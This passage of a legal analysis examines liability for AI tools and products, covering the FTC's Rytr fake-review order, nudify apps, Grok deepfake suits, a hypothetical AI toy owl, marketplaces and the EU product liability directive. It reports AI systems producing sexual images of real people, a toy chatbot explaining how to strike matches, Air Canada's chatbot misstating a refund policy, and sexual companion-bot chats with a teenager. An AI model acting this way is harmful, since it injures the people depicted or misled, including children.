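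Rytr, which had already withdrawn the template, settled. The FTC's notice in the Federal Register (2024) describes an order that bars the company from selling any service dedicated to, or promoted as, generating reviews, and requires it to file reports. Ferguson became chairman in 2025, and that July the White House told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to undo any that unduly burdened AI innovation. On 22 December, Ferguson and Mark Meador, the only two commissioners left, set the Rytr order aside with the company's consent, one year into its twenty-year term. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* notes that the FTC had reopened a decision on its own initiative only a handful of times in 25 years, nearly always to modify it.

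### Pencils and printers

The 2025 argument about means and instrumentalities has five steps:

1. A supplier that hands out no deceptive marketing material, and whose product isn't inherently deceptive, is liable only if it knew or had reason to know that its customers would deceive people.
2. Rytr created no deceptive marketing material.
3. Its tool had honest uses, such as a first draft that a real customer would correct.
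4. The complaint never alleged that Rytr knew, or had reason to know, that anyone was using the reviews to deceive, or even that anyone had posted one.
5. So Rytr didn't break the law.

Ferguson defends the first step by arguing that without it, a supplier would be liable merely because someone might misuse its product, and the makers of pencils, paper, printers and word processors would all be breaking the law. He could also cite a precedent from his opponents. Earlier in 2024, the FTC had dropped a ban on supplying the means to impersonate a business or government agency, after commenters warned that it would make unwitting suppliers strictly liable. The agency then proposed a version limited to suppliers who knew or had reason to know their products would be used that way.

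On unfairness, Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, objected that the FTC couldn't show a likely injury without pointing to a single posted review, and that it had ignored the tool's benefits. For example, a draft about shedding may remind a dog owner that her own dog has started to shed more, and she can say so in her review. Holyoak also objected to using settlements to advance theories that a court would probably reject, since other companies read the settlements and change their behaviour.

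The pencil comparison is a good argument for requiring knowledge, but it describes Rytr much less well, because a pencil doesn't generate details such as the roofer and a pencil maker has no record of what customers write.

### What the records showed

According to the FTC, Rytr's records showed that 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews, 114 more than 1,000, and 630 more than 100. One subscriber generated over 83,000 reviews of packing and moving services. Another generated over 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022, averaging about one every 68 seconds. A third generated hundreds for garage door repair companies in about a dozen cities, including Paramus and Tucson. A fourth signed up with a business email address and generated thousands of reviews for a business of the same name.

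It is hard to think of an honest explanation for these accounts. Rytr offered up to three versions of each review, which might inflate the totals, but a third of 83,000 is still far more house moves than anyone makes. The tool's design points the same way. Consumer Reports, a consumer group that supported the FTC's case, observed in comments quoted in MediaPost's *FTC Finalizes Settlement With AI Company Rytr* that the tool had few fields for facts about the product but several controls for tone and creativity. Someone designing a tool for real customers would presumably start with fields for their experience.

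One missing fact is how many people used the template for a review or two of things they had bought. The 24 heaviest users account for at least 240,000 reviews, so most of the reviews may well have been fake even if most of the users were honest. The FTC's claim that the tool had little or no legitimate use depends on whether reviews or users are counted, and it is not obvious which should be. Ferguson wrote that he might have supported the complaint if that claim were true.

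The other question is whether anyone at Rytr looked at the records, since the complaint describes them but never states that staff had seen them. "Reason to know" is a lower standard than actual knowledge, and a subscriber's 83,000 reviews of removal firms seem to meet it. The 2025 order dismisses this evidence because the complaint didn't connect it to any published review, which is a fair criticism. A better complaint could have alleged that Rytr kept serving these accounts after the pattern was plain.

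The order also overstates what its opponents had conceded. It cites the complaint as acknowledging that the tool could create an editable first draft, but the cited paragraph describes the tool only as producing "genuine-sounding, detailed reviews quickly and with little user effort".

Even on the stronger version of the case, a total ban went too far. The FTC could have required Rytr to cap the number of reviews per account and to base them only on facts the user entered. The 2025 order lifted the ban without imposing any such limit. Businesses that post fake reviews remain liable. Hogan Lovells reports that the FTC sent ten companies warning letters about its review rule on the day it lifted the ban.

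### How much a supplier must know

The FTC's "reason to know" test is one of the easier standards for plaintiffs to meet. Other areas of American law require them to prove more to hold a helper liable.

| Area of law | What the plaintiff must show about the supplier |
|---|---|
| FTC Act, product with honest uses | It knew or had reason to know that the customer would deceive |
| Trademark, *Inwood* (1982) | It kept supplying someone it knew or had reason to know was infringing |
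| Telemarketing Sales Rule | It gave substantial help and knew of the violation, or consciously avoided knowing |
| Terrorism, *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) | It took part consciously, voluntarily and culpably |
| Copyright, *Cox v. Sony* (2026) | It intended the infringement, and either induced it or tailored its service to it |

The telemarketing rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), prohibits "substantial assistance or support" to a seller or telemarketer who is breaking specified parts of it. A firm that provides calling software to a fraudster can't avoid liability by telling its staff not to open complaints. The FTC would have a harder time establishing liability if the complaints went unread only because the firm was disorganised.

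In *Taamneh*, the family of a man killed in an Islamic State (ISIS) attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued social media companies for aiding and abetting terrorism. They alleged that ISIS used the platforms and that the companies did little to prevent it. The Supreme Court unanimously held that these allegations did not establish aiding and abetting, because providing the same service to everyone and failing to remove a bad user falls far short of taking part in that user's wrongdoing.

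Copyright law has moved furthest in the suppliers' favour. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that Sony wasn't liable for selling video recorders, which people could use to copy television programmes illegally, because the machines had substantial lawful uses. Grokster's file-sharing software also had lawful uses, but the company lost in 2005 because there was evidence that it wanted people to infringe. It courted former users of Napster, an earlier service that a court had effectively shut down, made no attempt to filter out infringing files, and earned more from advertising as use increased. The Court warned that the missing filter alone wouldn't have been enough to make Grokster liable.

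The record labels that sued Cox Communications, an internet provider, in *Cox v. Sony* had much better evidence of knowledge. They had sent Cox more than 163,000 notices of alleged infringement in two years. In that time Cox cut off 32 subscribers for repeated infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the labels $1 billion, but on 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Cox, 9–0. Ochoa explains in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that seven justices now hold a provider liable only if it actively encouraged infringement or its service has no substantial lawful use. Continuing to provide the service while knowing about infringement is not enough. Justices Sotomayor and Jackson would have kept ordinary aiding and abetting as a further ground, but they thought the labels' claim failed on that ground too, because a notice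 identified an internet connection and not the person using it.

Suppose the owl's toymaker asks an AI writing service for 2,000 reviews by parents who don't exist. An employee reads the request, and the service supplies the reviews. Under the FTC's test, the service is liable if the toymaker posts them. If the courts applied the *Cox* test to deception, the service would not be liable unless it had advertised itself for fake reviews or had no real lawful use.

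*Cox* is a copyright decision, so it doesn't overrule *Waltham Watch*. But Ferguson's dissent relied on *Sony* and *Grokster* as statements of principles found throughout the law, and a tool supplier could now rely on *Cox* in the same way. Ochoa expects defendants in trademark cases to make this argument.

AI suppliers that compare themselves to makers of video recorders or to internet providers would have to show why two differences don't matter. Ochoa notes that the maker of a video recorder has no further contact with the buyer, whereas a service provider has a continuing relationship and can end it. Also, an internet provider only carries what its users send, while Rytr's service generated the reviews.

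### Apps that do little else

A *nudify* app turns a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic fake nude. Its legitimate uses, such as an adult altering a picture of himself, are rare, so it is about as close to a punch board as software gets. It would probably also count as "tailored" to wrongdoing under a test like the one in *Cox*. But the FTC's rule fits these apps poorly because it covers deceiving consumers. A schoolgirl whose classmate makes a fake nude of her hasn't bought anything, and the classmate knows that the picture is fake.

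Authorities have therefore used other laws. In August 2024 the San Francisco city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify websites, which had drawn more than 200 million visits in six months. In June 2025 Meta sued a Hong Kong company that kept advertising nudify apps on Facebook and Instagram after Meta removed its ads. Texas and California have passed laws aimed at nudify operators, according to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law*.

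The Minnesota Legislature's *CHAPTER 72--H.F.No. 1606* prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service from letting users nudify images of identifiable people, or from doing it for them. It also prohibits anyone from advertising or promoting such a service. The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The person in the picture can sue for up to three times their actual damages, plus punitive damages.

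The statute doesn't explicitly require that the operator or advertiser knew anything, though a court might interpret "allow" to require some knowledge. It also has no exception for consent. A video maker paid to recommend a nudify app would violate it even if she disclosed the payment and everything she said was true. The woman shown in a fake nude could apparently sue both the video maker and the operator. This statute puts promoters at risk more directly than any other law in this area because it makes promoting the product itself unlawful.

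General tools are harder to deal with because ordinary image editors can also produce fake nudes. Minnesota exempts services that require the user's "technical skill", which it defines as a substantial application of individual skill and judgment in shaping the result. Painting a fake nude by hand in Photoshop takes that kind of skill, but typing a sentence into a chatbot doesn't. The exemption therefore depends on how easy the abuse is, not on how much of the tool's use is lawful. That makes some sense, since an easy tool lets one teenager target a whole class. But a company with millions of lawful users can then be liable for failing to block one kind of request.

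xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and its image generator, sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect, arguing that it restricts free speech. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge denies X.AI’s attempt to stop Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), only one of 198 legislators voted against the bill. A federal judge refused to suspend the law on 31 July and again on 4 September, largely because xAI had waited so long to sue. On 2 October an appeals court temporarily blocked the law, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

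### Grok

Grok answers questions, writes code and draws landscapes, so it isn't inherently a tool for abuse. But users have also made sexual images of real people with it, and some of those people are suing xAI. One woman posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on X. The next day she found that Grok had turned it into a revealing bikini picture and posted it on X, where it stayed for three days. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026) describes her proposed class action, filed in California on 23 January. She alleges that xAI knew of the danger and, unlike Google and OpenAI, didn't filter sexual and abusive material out of its training data.

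Her claims include defective design, negligence, public nuisance and defamation. None requires a court to find that xAI helped someone else do wrong, because she alleges that xAI's own product made and published the picture. Holyoak could argue that Rytr only produced drafts and that its users decided whether to deceive anyone. That argument is much weaker for sexual images, particularly of children, because making the picture is already a wrong. The lack of proof of publication, which defeated the case against Rytr, wouldn't matter for such images.

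In March the law firm Lieff Cabraser (2026) filed a class action for minors, alleging that people used xAI's image generator to make sexual images of real children, partly through apps to which xAI had licensed its technology. Two Arkansas families have also sued over images of their daughters, who are under 15.

Of the allegations against xAI, the licensing one most resembles *Waltham Watch*. If xAI licensed its model to an ordinary photo app whose users found a way to abuse it, xAI would have a reasonable defence that it didn't know about the abuse. If the licensee was selling undressed pictures and xAI could see the requests arriving, xAI would be in much the same position as the clockmaker who watched another firm misuse its name. Plaintiffs have made similar aiding and abetting claims against Google over a chatbot company it worked with.

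On the day the first class action was filed, 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI demanding that it stop Grok from making such images. For anything Grok produced after that letter, xAI can hardly argue that it had no reason to know of the problem.

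## When selling or passing on an AI product makes someone liable

The shop that sold the owl probably isn't liable under the laws covered so far, because it made no claim about the filter and had no reason to know what the owl would tell a six-year-old about matches. Product law can still make it pay for the child's burns. In states that follow the traditional rule, she only has to show that the shop was in the business of selling toys, that the owl was defective when the shop sold it, and that the defect caused the burns.

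AI makes two parts of that rule uncertain. Courts disagree about whether software is a product and whether a business that handles a product without ever owning it is a seller.

### Why a shop answers for the maker's defect

The traditional rule is section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which the American Law Institute published in 1965. It makes a business that sells a dangerously defective product liable for the physical harm the product causes, even if the seller took all possible care. The seller must deal in products of that kind, so a parent who sells a used product at a yard sale is not liable under this rule. Most states have adopted section 402A, according to the European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026), while the newer Third Restatement, which relies more on negligence, has not been generally accepted.

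The California Supreme Court gave the classic reasons for holding retailers liable as well as manufacturers in *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Company* (1964). Vandermark had bought a new Ford from a dealer and crashed it about six weeks later, apparently because of a brake defect. The dealer's contract limited what it owed him, but the court held that this made no difference. Justice Roger Traynor wrote that retailers are part of the business of supplying goods to the public and should bear the cost of injuries. He added that a retailer may be the only part of that business the victim can realistically sue, or may be able to press the manufacturer for safer goods. The retailer and manufacturer can also settle who finally pays as part of their continuing business relationship.

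Only some of these reasons apply well to the shop that sold the owl. A Ford dealer sells one maker's cars for years and has some influence with it. A shop that buys a few hundred owls has almost no influence with the toymaker, and it can't inspect a language model that runs on someone else's servers. But if the toymaker is a brand name that disappears after Christmas, the shop may be the only business the family can find.

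### Innocent sellers

Many state legislatures considered the rule too hard on shops and passed *innocent seller* statutes. In Texas, a seller that didn't make the product is liable only if the claimant proves one of several exceptions, such as that the seller helped to design the product, altered it, controlled its warnings, knew about the defect, or made a false factual statement that the buyer relied on. Another exception applies if the manufacturer is insolvent or beyond the court's jurisdiction. In Illinois, the court dismisses the claim against a shop that names the manufacturer in a sworn statement, but the claimant can bring it back if the manufacturer turns out to be unable to pay.

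Suppose a Texas shop sold the owl. If the toymaker has $20 million and a Texas court can hear a claim against it, the shop is generally not liable. If the toymaker has closed, the shop is liable. It may also be liable if its catalogue repeated the claim that the filter never failed a test and the girl's parents relied on it. The exception for knowledge discourages shops from reading PIRG's reports, because a shop that learns of a defect could lose its protection. But the statute requires actual knowledge, and last year's report on another company's bear probably wouldn't show that a shop knew of a defect in the owl.

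This is a fairly sensible compromise on the economics set out earlier. If the maker can pay, suing it directly saves the cost of a second claim by the shop against the maker. Making the shop liable when the maker can't pay gives the shop a reason to choose suppliers with money or insurance.

### Whether software is a product

Product liability law developed around physical goods. The Third Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property, but also includes other things that people distribute and use in a sufficiently similar way.

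The best-known case on the other side is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate what they had picked, and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book aren't a product. It had treated aeronautical charts as products because pilots use them as technical tools, and it remarked that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might be a product too. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), another federal appeals court refused to treat as a product a risk score that New Jersey judges used in deciding whom to release before trial. A man released under that system had allegedly killed the claimant's son.

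A chatbot falls somewhere between the mushroom book and the chart. The dispute hardly affects the stuffed owl, since courts readily treat the software inside a physical object as part of it, and the shop can't argue in its defense that it sold only the fabric. The dispute matters a great deal for an owl that exists only as a phone app.

In November 2023 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who is handling federal suits by young users against social media companies, assessed the platforms feature by feature rather than deciding whether a whole platform is a product. She asked whether each alleged defect resembled a defect in a physical product or was a complaint about ideas and expression. She found that weak parental controls and age checks did resemble product defects, because physical products also have locks to protect children. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida reasoned similarly about a companion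 chatbot in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*.

Under this approach, a court would probably let the girl's family sue over the owl app's filter but not over the sentence about matches. The two are harder to separate than they seem, since the filter is defective only because of the sentences it lets through.

Other judges disagree. Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who is handling the parallel suits in California's state courts, ruled a month before Gonzalez Rogers that the platforms weren't products, but let the claims go ahead as negligence. The European Law Institute reports that a jury in the state litigation has since found Meta and YouTube liable for the design of their platforms and for failing to warn. So a software company can be held liable for its design without any court calling the software a product. But a negligence claim will fail against an app store or a shop that was reasonably careful.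 Whether software counts as a product therefore matters more to intermediaries than to the developer, which a claimant can also try to prove negligent.

The American Law Institute is drafting principles on civil liability for AI. In June 2026, its advisers discussed a draft that addresses the distinction between products and services. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products, but neither the bill nor the draft principles are law.

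### What counts as a defect in a chatbot

The girl's family also has to prove that the owl was defective, and each of the three kinds of defect raises different problems.

A *manufacturing defect* is a departure from the intended design. If the toymaker's specification called for the latest filter and one batch of owls left the factory with an old one, those owls have a manufacturing defect, and nobody needs to show that a better design existed. The family might argue that the answer about matches is also a manufacturing defect, since the toymaker never intended the owl to give it, but every owl runs the same model with the same instructions, and any of them could have given that answer because language models' responses vary. If every unwanted answer were a manufacturing defect, sellers would be liable for harm from anything a chatbot gets wrong, and courts will probably resist that.

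A *design defect* is therefore the more natural claim. A similarly priced toy that cuts off dangerous talk, as the Kumma bear did in PIRG's 2026 tests, would be excellent evidence that a reasonable alternative design existed. Some states also let claimants argue that a product failed to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect, which favours the family even more. Parents don't expect a toy for four-year-olds to explain how to strike a match. They might well expect that of a general chatbot, so the same answer from the same model could make the owl defective but not the chatbot.

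The third kind of defect is an inadequate warning. The toymaker could print on the box that the owl sometimes gives unsuitable answers in long conversations and that an adult should stay in the room. That might help a parent, but a four-year-old can't read it, and the visiting friend's parents never saw the box. A warning also doesn't excuse the toymaker for a danger that a reasonable design would have removed.

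The Third Restatement holds a seller responsible for failures in design or warnings by the seller or by anyone earlier in the chain of distribution. If a toymaker should have used a better filter in an AI toy owl, a shop that sells the owl without that filter is liable, however careful the shop was.

The shop has a defence if the defect did not exist when the toy left its hands, which a seller of kettles can rarely argue. If the toymaker replaced the language model in February, the shop can argue that the owl it sold in November was a different and safer toy. The family may struggle to prove which version was running on the day of the fire, since only the toymaker and the developer are likely to have the records.

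### When a marketplace is a seller

The online marketplace in the owl's story took payment and delivered the toy but never owned it. Amazon has often been in this position, and the dozens of product liability suits against it have had mixed outcomes, according to Consumer Reports.

Angela Bolger bought a replacement laptop battery on Amazon from a seller listed as "E-Life", the trading name of a Hong Kong company. She alleged that it exploded several months later and burned her badly. The Hong Kong company never appeared in court. Amazon had stored the battery, charged Bolger for it and shipped it in Amazon packaging. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable, regardless of what its role was called, because it had placed itself between the seller and the buyer. Following *Vandermark* closely, the court reasoned that Amazon might be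 the only defendant within reach, could press its merchants for safer goods, and could make them cover its losses. In 2021 another California appeals court extended the rule to a hoverboard that the merchant, not Amazon, had shipped.

In *Amazon v. McMillan* (2021), the Texas Supreme Court ruled that Amazon wasn't a seller of a remote control that a family had bought from a merchant on its site. The family's 19-month-old had swallowed the remote's battery and suffered permanent injuries, and the merchant couldn't be found. The court held that when a product is sold, the sellers are those who gave up title to it somewhere along the chain. Amazon had stored and delivered the remote but never held title to it.

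California's judges were extending a rule that judges had made, so they could ask who was best placed to prevent injuries and pay for them, while the Texas court was interpreting a statute. Whether a company held title is easy to check, but it has little to do with whether the company could have prevented an injury, and a marketplace can draft its contracts to avoid taking title. The title test also produces an odd result when combined with the Texas innocent seller statute. A small toy shop that had bought and resold the same remote could have been liable because the maker was out of reach. Amazon, which never held title, wasn't liable because the statute's exceptions apply only to sellers.

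### A duty to recall

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which can order recalls, uses a different definition. Arnold & Porter's *Amazon Is a CPSA Distributor of Products* (2024) explains that under the Consumer Product Safety Act, a distributor is a person to whom a product is "delivered or sold" for distribution. A business can therefore be a distributor without buying anything. The Act puts logistics firms that only store or carry goods in a separate category. Amazon argued that it belonged there because it never took title to the goods, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *CPSC Changes Rules for Amazon* (2025).

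In July 2024 the Commission decided unanimously that Amazon was a distributor of more than 400,000 products sold by other merchants through its Fulfilled by Amazon service. The products were carbon monoxide detectors that didn't work properly, hairdryers without protection against electrocution, and children's sleepwear that failed flammability standards. The Commission cited Amazon's control over everything from pricing and payment to returns and recalls, in a passage quoted by Consumer Reports. A final order in January 2025 required Amazon to notify and refund buyers.

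Amazon sued in Maryland two months later. The two sides discussed a settlement during part of the following winter, according to Product Safety Letter's *Amazon-CPSC Settlement Pushed Back to at Least April* (2026). On 24 November 2026 the court ruled for the agency and dismissed Amazon's suit, the CPSC announced. Amazon may appeal. It said it was reviewing its options and had already carried out many of the remedies, according to Morningstar's *Judge Dismisses Amazon Challenge to Consumer Product Safety Commission Orders* (2026).

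The ruling concerns recalls, so it doesn't give the burned girl a claim against the marketplace or change what "seller" means in Texas. It could still protect other children, because a marketplace knows who bought every owl and can write to them all. But the Act covers an "article" and its component parts, which fits a stuffed toy much better than an app.

### App stores and cloud marketplaces

Now suppose the toymaker sells the owl only as an app. The app store decides which apps to admit, hosts the copy the family downloads, takes the payment and keeps a commission. It can also remove an app, whereas a toy shop can't remove a toy once a family has taken it home.

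Most of the factors that persuaded the court in *Bolger* are present here. The store stands between maker and user, may be the only party the family can find, and can refuse to list an unsafe app. A court that required the store to have held title would find that it never did, but that test doesn't work well for software, since developers usually license copies and keep ownership. American courts have long held businesses that lease out products strictly liable, so the absence of a sale needn't rule out liability. The family would still have to persuade the court that strict liability covers the store and that the app was a product, and the store would probably also plead Section 230. The claim therefore isn't strong, although an app store isn't obviously less able to prevent harm than the shop that sold the stuffed owl.

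In *Bolger* and the CPSC case, control counted against Amazon. An app store that starts testing chatbot apps for children gains control, and so looks a little more like a seller. The effect is probably small for the largest stores, which already have so much control that one more check adds little. Testing increases the risk of liability more for a small store that only hosts files.

Cloud marketplaces, where businesses choose among AI models from many developers, are less directly connected to the injury because they pass on a component to the toymaker rather than selling the toy. A marketplace that only lists a model and sends the toymaker to the developer resembles a trade catalogue. One that runs the model on its own computers and bills the toymaker for each answer is supplying the model that told the girl how to strike a match, though it may argue that it provides a service rather than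 a product. Marketplaces usually have far more money than the toymaker, so claimants have good reason to test these arguments when a toymaker can't pay.

### The European order of liability

The EU's Directive 2024/2853 settles much of what is still disputed in American courts. It covers software, including AI systems, whether they run on a device or in the cloud. It doesn't cover services as such, so the line between products and services remains, though in a different place.

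The European Law Institute, an independent body whose earlier proposals influenced the directive, suggests deciding whether software is a product or part of a service by asking who is using it. A taxi passenger, for example, relies on a company that uses the car, whereas someone who buys a car uses it themselves. The institute would look at who chose the software, who decides when to run it, who types the prompts and who checks the results. By that test, an app that examines a customer's photograph of a mole is a product. When a hospital runs similar software and interprets the result for a patient, the hospital is providing a service, though the software's maker is still liable for a defective product. The institute thinks a companion chatbot is clearly a product. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle how to distinguish products from services under the directive.

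This test isn't needed for the talking owl, because its language model is clearly a component. A digital service counts as a component if the manufacturer controls it and the product can't perform one of its functions without it, and the owl can't talk without the model.

Information isn't a product either. In the *Krone* case of 2021, the Court of Justice held that harmful advice in a health column did not make the newspaper a defective product. The institute illustrates the limit of this rule with a horseradish remedy that should stay on the skin for eight minutes, not eight hours. A platform that merely displays a user's mistaken recipe is in the newspaper's position, but if the platform's AI composes the recipe, the software itself has caused the injury. On this reading, the owl's own sentence about matches falls within the directive, but a judge following the American feature-by-feature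 approach might exclude it as expression.

European law also has one test of defect instead of three. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Several presumptions help the claimant. For instance, a court may presume a defect if the product malfunctions obviously in ordinary use or the defendant won't disclose relevant evidence.

The EU rule differs most from the American one in the order in which businesses become liable, which *The New EU Product Liability Reform* (Michot and Kristensen, 2026) sets out. Suppose a family in Zagreb bought the owl from a toymaker in Singapore.

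1. The toymaker is liable wherever it is based, and so is the maker of a defective component.
2. Because the toymaker is outside the EU, its importer and any authorised representative in the EU are liable too.
3. If there is neither, the fulfilment service provider that stored and dispatched the owl is liable.
4. If the family can't identify any of these businesses in the EU, it can ask a distributor, such as the shop, to name one or to name its own supplier. A distributor that doesn't do so within a month is liable itself.
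5. An online platform is in the same position as a distributor, but only if an average consumer would think that the platform, or someone under its control, was supplying the product.

A marketplace that warehouses and dispatches a toy owl with no importer is a fulfilment service provider, and it is liable even if it names the toymaker immediately. It doesn't matter whether the marketplace held title to the owl, which was the question in the Texas case.

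| Who passed on the owl | California | Texas | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop that bought and resold it | Strictly liable | Released, with exceptions | Liable if it can't name a supplier within a month |
| Marketplace that stored and shipped it | Strictly liable | Not a seller | Liable if the maker is outside the EU and has no importer or representative there |
| Marketplace that listed it and took payment | Probably strictly liable | Not a seller | Liable only if it seemed to be the supplier and can't name one |
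| App store, if the owl is an app | Undecided | Undecided, but title points against it | Probably the same as a marketplace that only lists |

App stores normally show the developer's name on each listing, so it is hard to argue that consumers think the store is the supplier. The rule on platforms mostly does not apply to cloud marketplaces, because it covers platforms where consumers buy from traders. Free and open-source models are outside the directive when nobody supplies them as part of a business. If a toymaker builds such a model into a toy owl, the toymaker is liable for the model's defects, but the volunteers who wrote the model are not.

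The directive's order of liability depends on where businesses are and whether the family can find them, not on whether they can pay. If the toymaker is in Munich and bankrupt, the shop can name it and owe nothing, whereas in Texas or Illinois the maker's insolvency would make the shop liable again. Member states may set up compensation schemes to cover that gap, but the directive doesn't require them to. European law therefore gives shops a strong reason to know their suppliers' names, but much less reason to ask about their finances.

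The directive is stricter than American law about shops' liability for later updates. Article 11 generally lets a business avoid liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it supplied the product. That defence isn't available if the defect came from software, including updates, that the manufacturer still controlled. A shop that is liable because it couldn't name a supplier would apparently be liable for the toymaker's February update too.

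Member states generally can't add stricter rules of their own. In *Skov v. Bilka* (2006), a dispute over eggs with salmonella, the Court of Justice held that Denmark couldn't make a shop liable for the producer's defects regardless of fault, as *Vandermark* more or less does. Denmark could, however, make the shop answer for the producer's negligence. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, since updated) reports that Denmark's draft law keeps such a rule and presumes fault, so distributors must show that neither they nor anyone above them in the chain was negligent. Reed Smith, in *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), doubts whether the rule falls entirely outside the directive's ban on stricter national rules. A Danish shop would find it hard to prove that a language model's developer had been careful.

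### Which countries are ready

The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, so a product first supplied in the EU on 9 December comes under the new rules. The original cutoff was 9 December, but the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed it. Products placed on the market earlier stay under the 1985 directive.

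Each country has to pass its own law by 9 December. According to Reed Smith, only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had done so by August 2026. Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October and published it on 27 October. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria had consulted on a draft but had no government bill before parliament as of 4 December.

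If a country is late in putting the directive into national law, an injured person can't rely on the directive itself against a shop, because directives bind governments, not private businesses. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as its wording allows, and someone who loses out may be able to claim damages from the state. A family in Madrid could have to argue that Spain's existing law already covers a talking owl's software, while a family in Zagreb can cite Croatia's statute.

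## When building with someone else's AI makes a firm liable

The law places more responsibility on a firm that sells a finished product than on one that supplies a part for it. The toymaker didn't train the model that told a six-year-old how to strike a match, but this defense mostly fails because the toymaker sold the finished owl. The developer can often avoid liability by arguing that it supplied the model and had no part in making the owl.

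### The maker of the finished product

In *Vandermark*, the 1964 case about the Ford that crashed, the California Supreme Court also held that a manufacturer can't avoid strict liability by tracing the defect to a part that someone else supplied. The EU directive has the same rule. So if the owl was defective, the toymaker is liable for the burns even if the defect comes entirely from the developer's model.

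The toymaker can fairly be held liable, though that may seem harsh on a small firm that can't see inside the model. It chose the model, decided that it was fit for four-year-olds, and could have spent a week asking the finished owl about fire. Similarly, a bicycle maker that buys its forks from a foundry may know little about metal, but it can test a fork before anyone rides on it.

The toymaker has a better chance of defeating a negligence claim. If it asked the developer for safety results, received good ones and ran sensible tests of its own, a jury may decide that it took reasonable care.

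### Blaming the machine

In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline refused to pay because its policy didn't allow claims after travel. It argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected this argument in February 2024 and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites the case on a firm's responsibility for its automated agents, although the tribunal's decisions don't bind any court.

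The argument that the AI itself is responsible fails because a chatbot isn't a legal person. Nobody can sue it, and it has no money. Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has explicitly barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from claiming as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. According to the website Humanoid Liability, defendants can still argue that the AI didn't cause the injury, that the harm wasn't foreseeable, that the claimant shares the fault, or that the defendant took ordinary care.

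Foreseeability will probably matter most. The toymaker could say that nobody could have predicted that particular sentence about matches, but Blycha and colleagues answer that the legal test is whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not exactly how it came about, and that firms ought to know about such harms from published incidents. After PIRG's report on the Kumma bear, a toymaker would struggle to convince a jury that it had never thought a chatbot toy might discuss matches.

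Suppliers have a related excuse, that the customer made the decision. Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software, and got none. He alleges that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday argued that it wasn't the employer. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let Mobley pursue the claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly handed it the job of rejecting candidates. She reasoned that discrimination law would lose much of its force if it covered people who screen applicants but not software that does the same. She didn't decide whether Workday had discriminated.

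### The supplier of a part

Section 5 of the Third Restatement makes a component supplier liable for harm from the finished product if the component itself was defective and caused the harm. The supplier is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

Otherwise the supplier isn't liable. A firm that sells valves doesn't have to study every machine that might contain one. The commentary on section 5 adds that a supplier hasn't substantially participated if it merely designs a part to the buyer's specifications. It also says the supplier needn't warn a sophisticated buyer that the part is unsuited to the buyer's special purpose.

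The developer's model is probably not defective just because it explains how to strike a match. An adult who asks a general-purpose chatbot about matches wants an answer, and a model that gives one is working properly. But if the developer had sold a children's version that was supposed to refuse such questions and it answered them, that version would probably be defective.

To show substantial participation, the girl's family would need evidence that the developer and the toymaker actually worked together. It would help if the developer's engineers knew the product was a toy for four-year-olds, helped write the owl's instructions and recommended the filter settings. Opening a standard account for the toymaker and sending it a manual would not be enough.

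It is less clear whether the toymaker counts as a sophisticated buyer. It knows much more than the developer about children and toys but much less about how language models fail, and the fire resulted from a combination of how children use toys and how language models fail.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The best-known case to test these rules on a chatbot began after Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued, and what follows is her account.

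Sewell started using Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters, in April 2023. The app was then rated suitable for children 12 and over. He talked mostly with characters based on the television series *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were sexual. Within a couple of months he was spending more time alone in his room, and he gave up basketball. He wrote in his journal that he couldn't go a day without one of the characters. A therapist who didn't know about the app attributed his troubles to social media. In February 2024 his parents took his phone away. Five days later he found it, exchanged a few last messages with the character, and killed himself.

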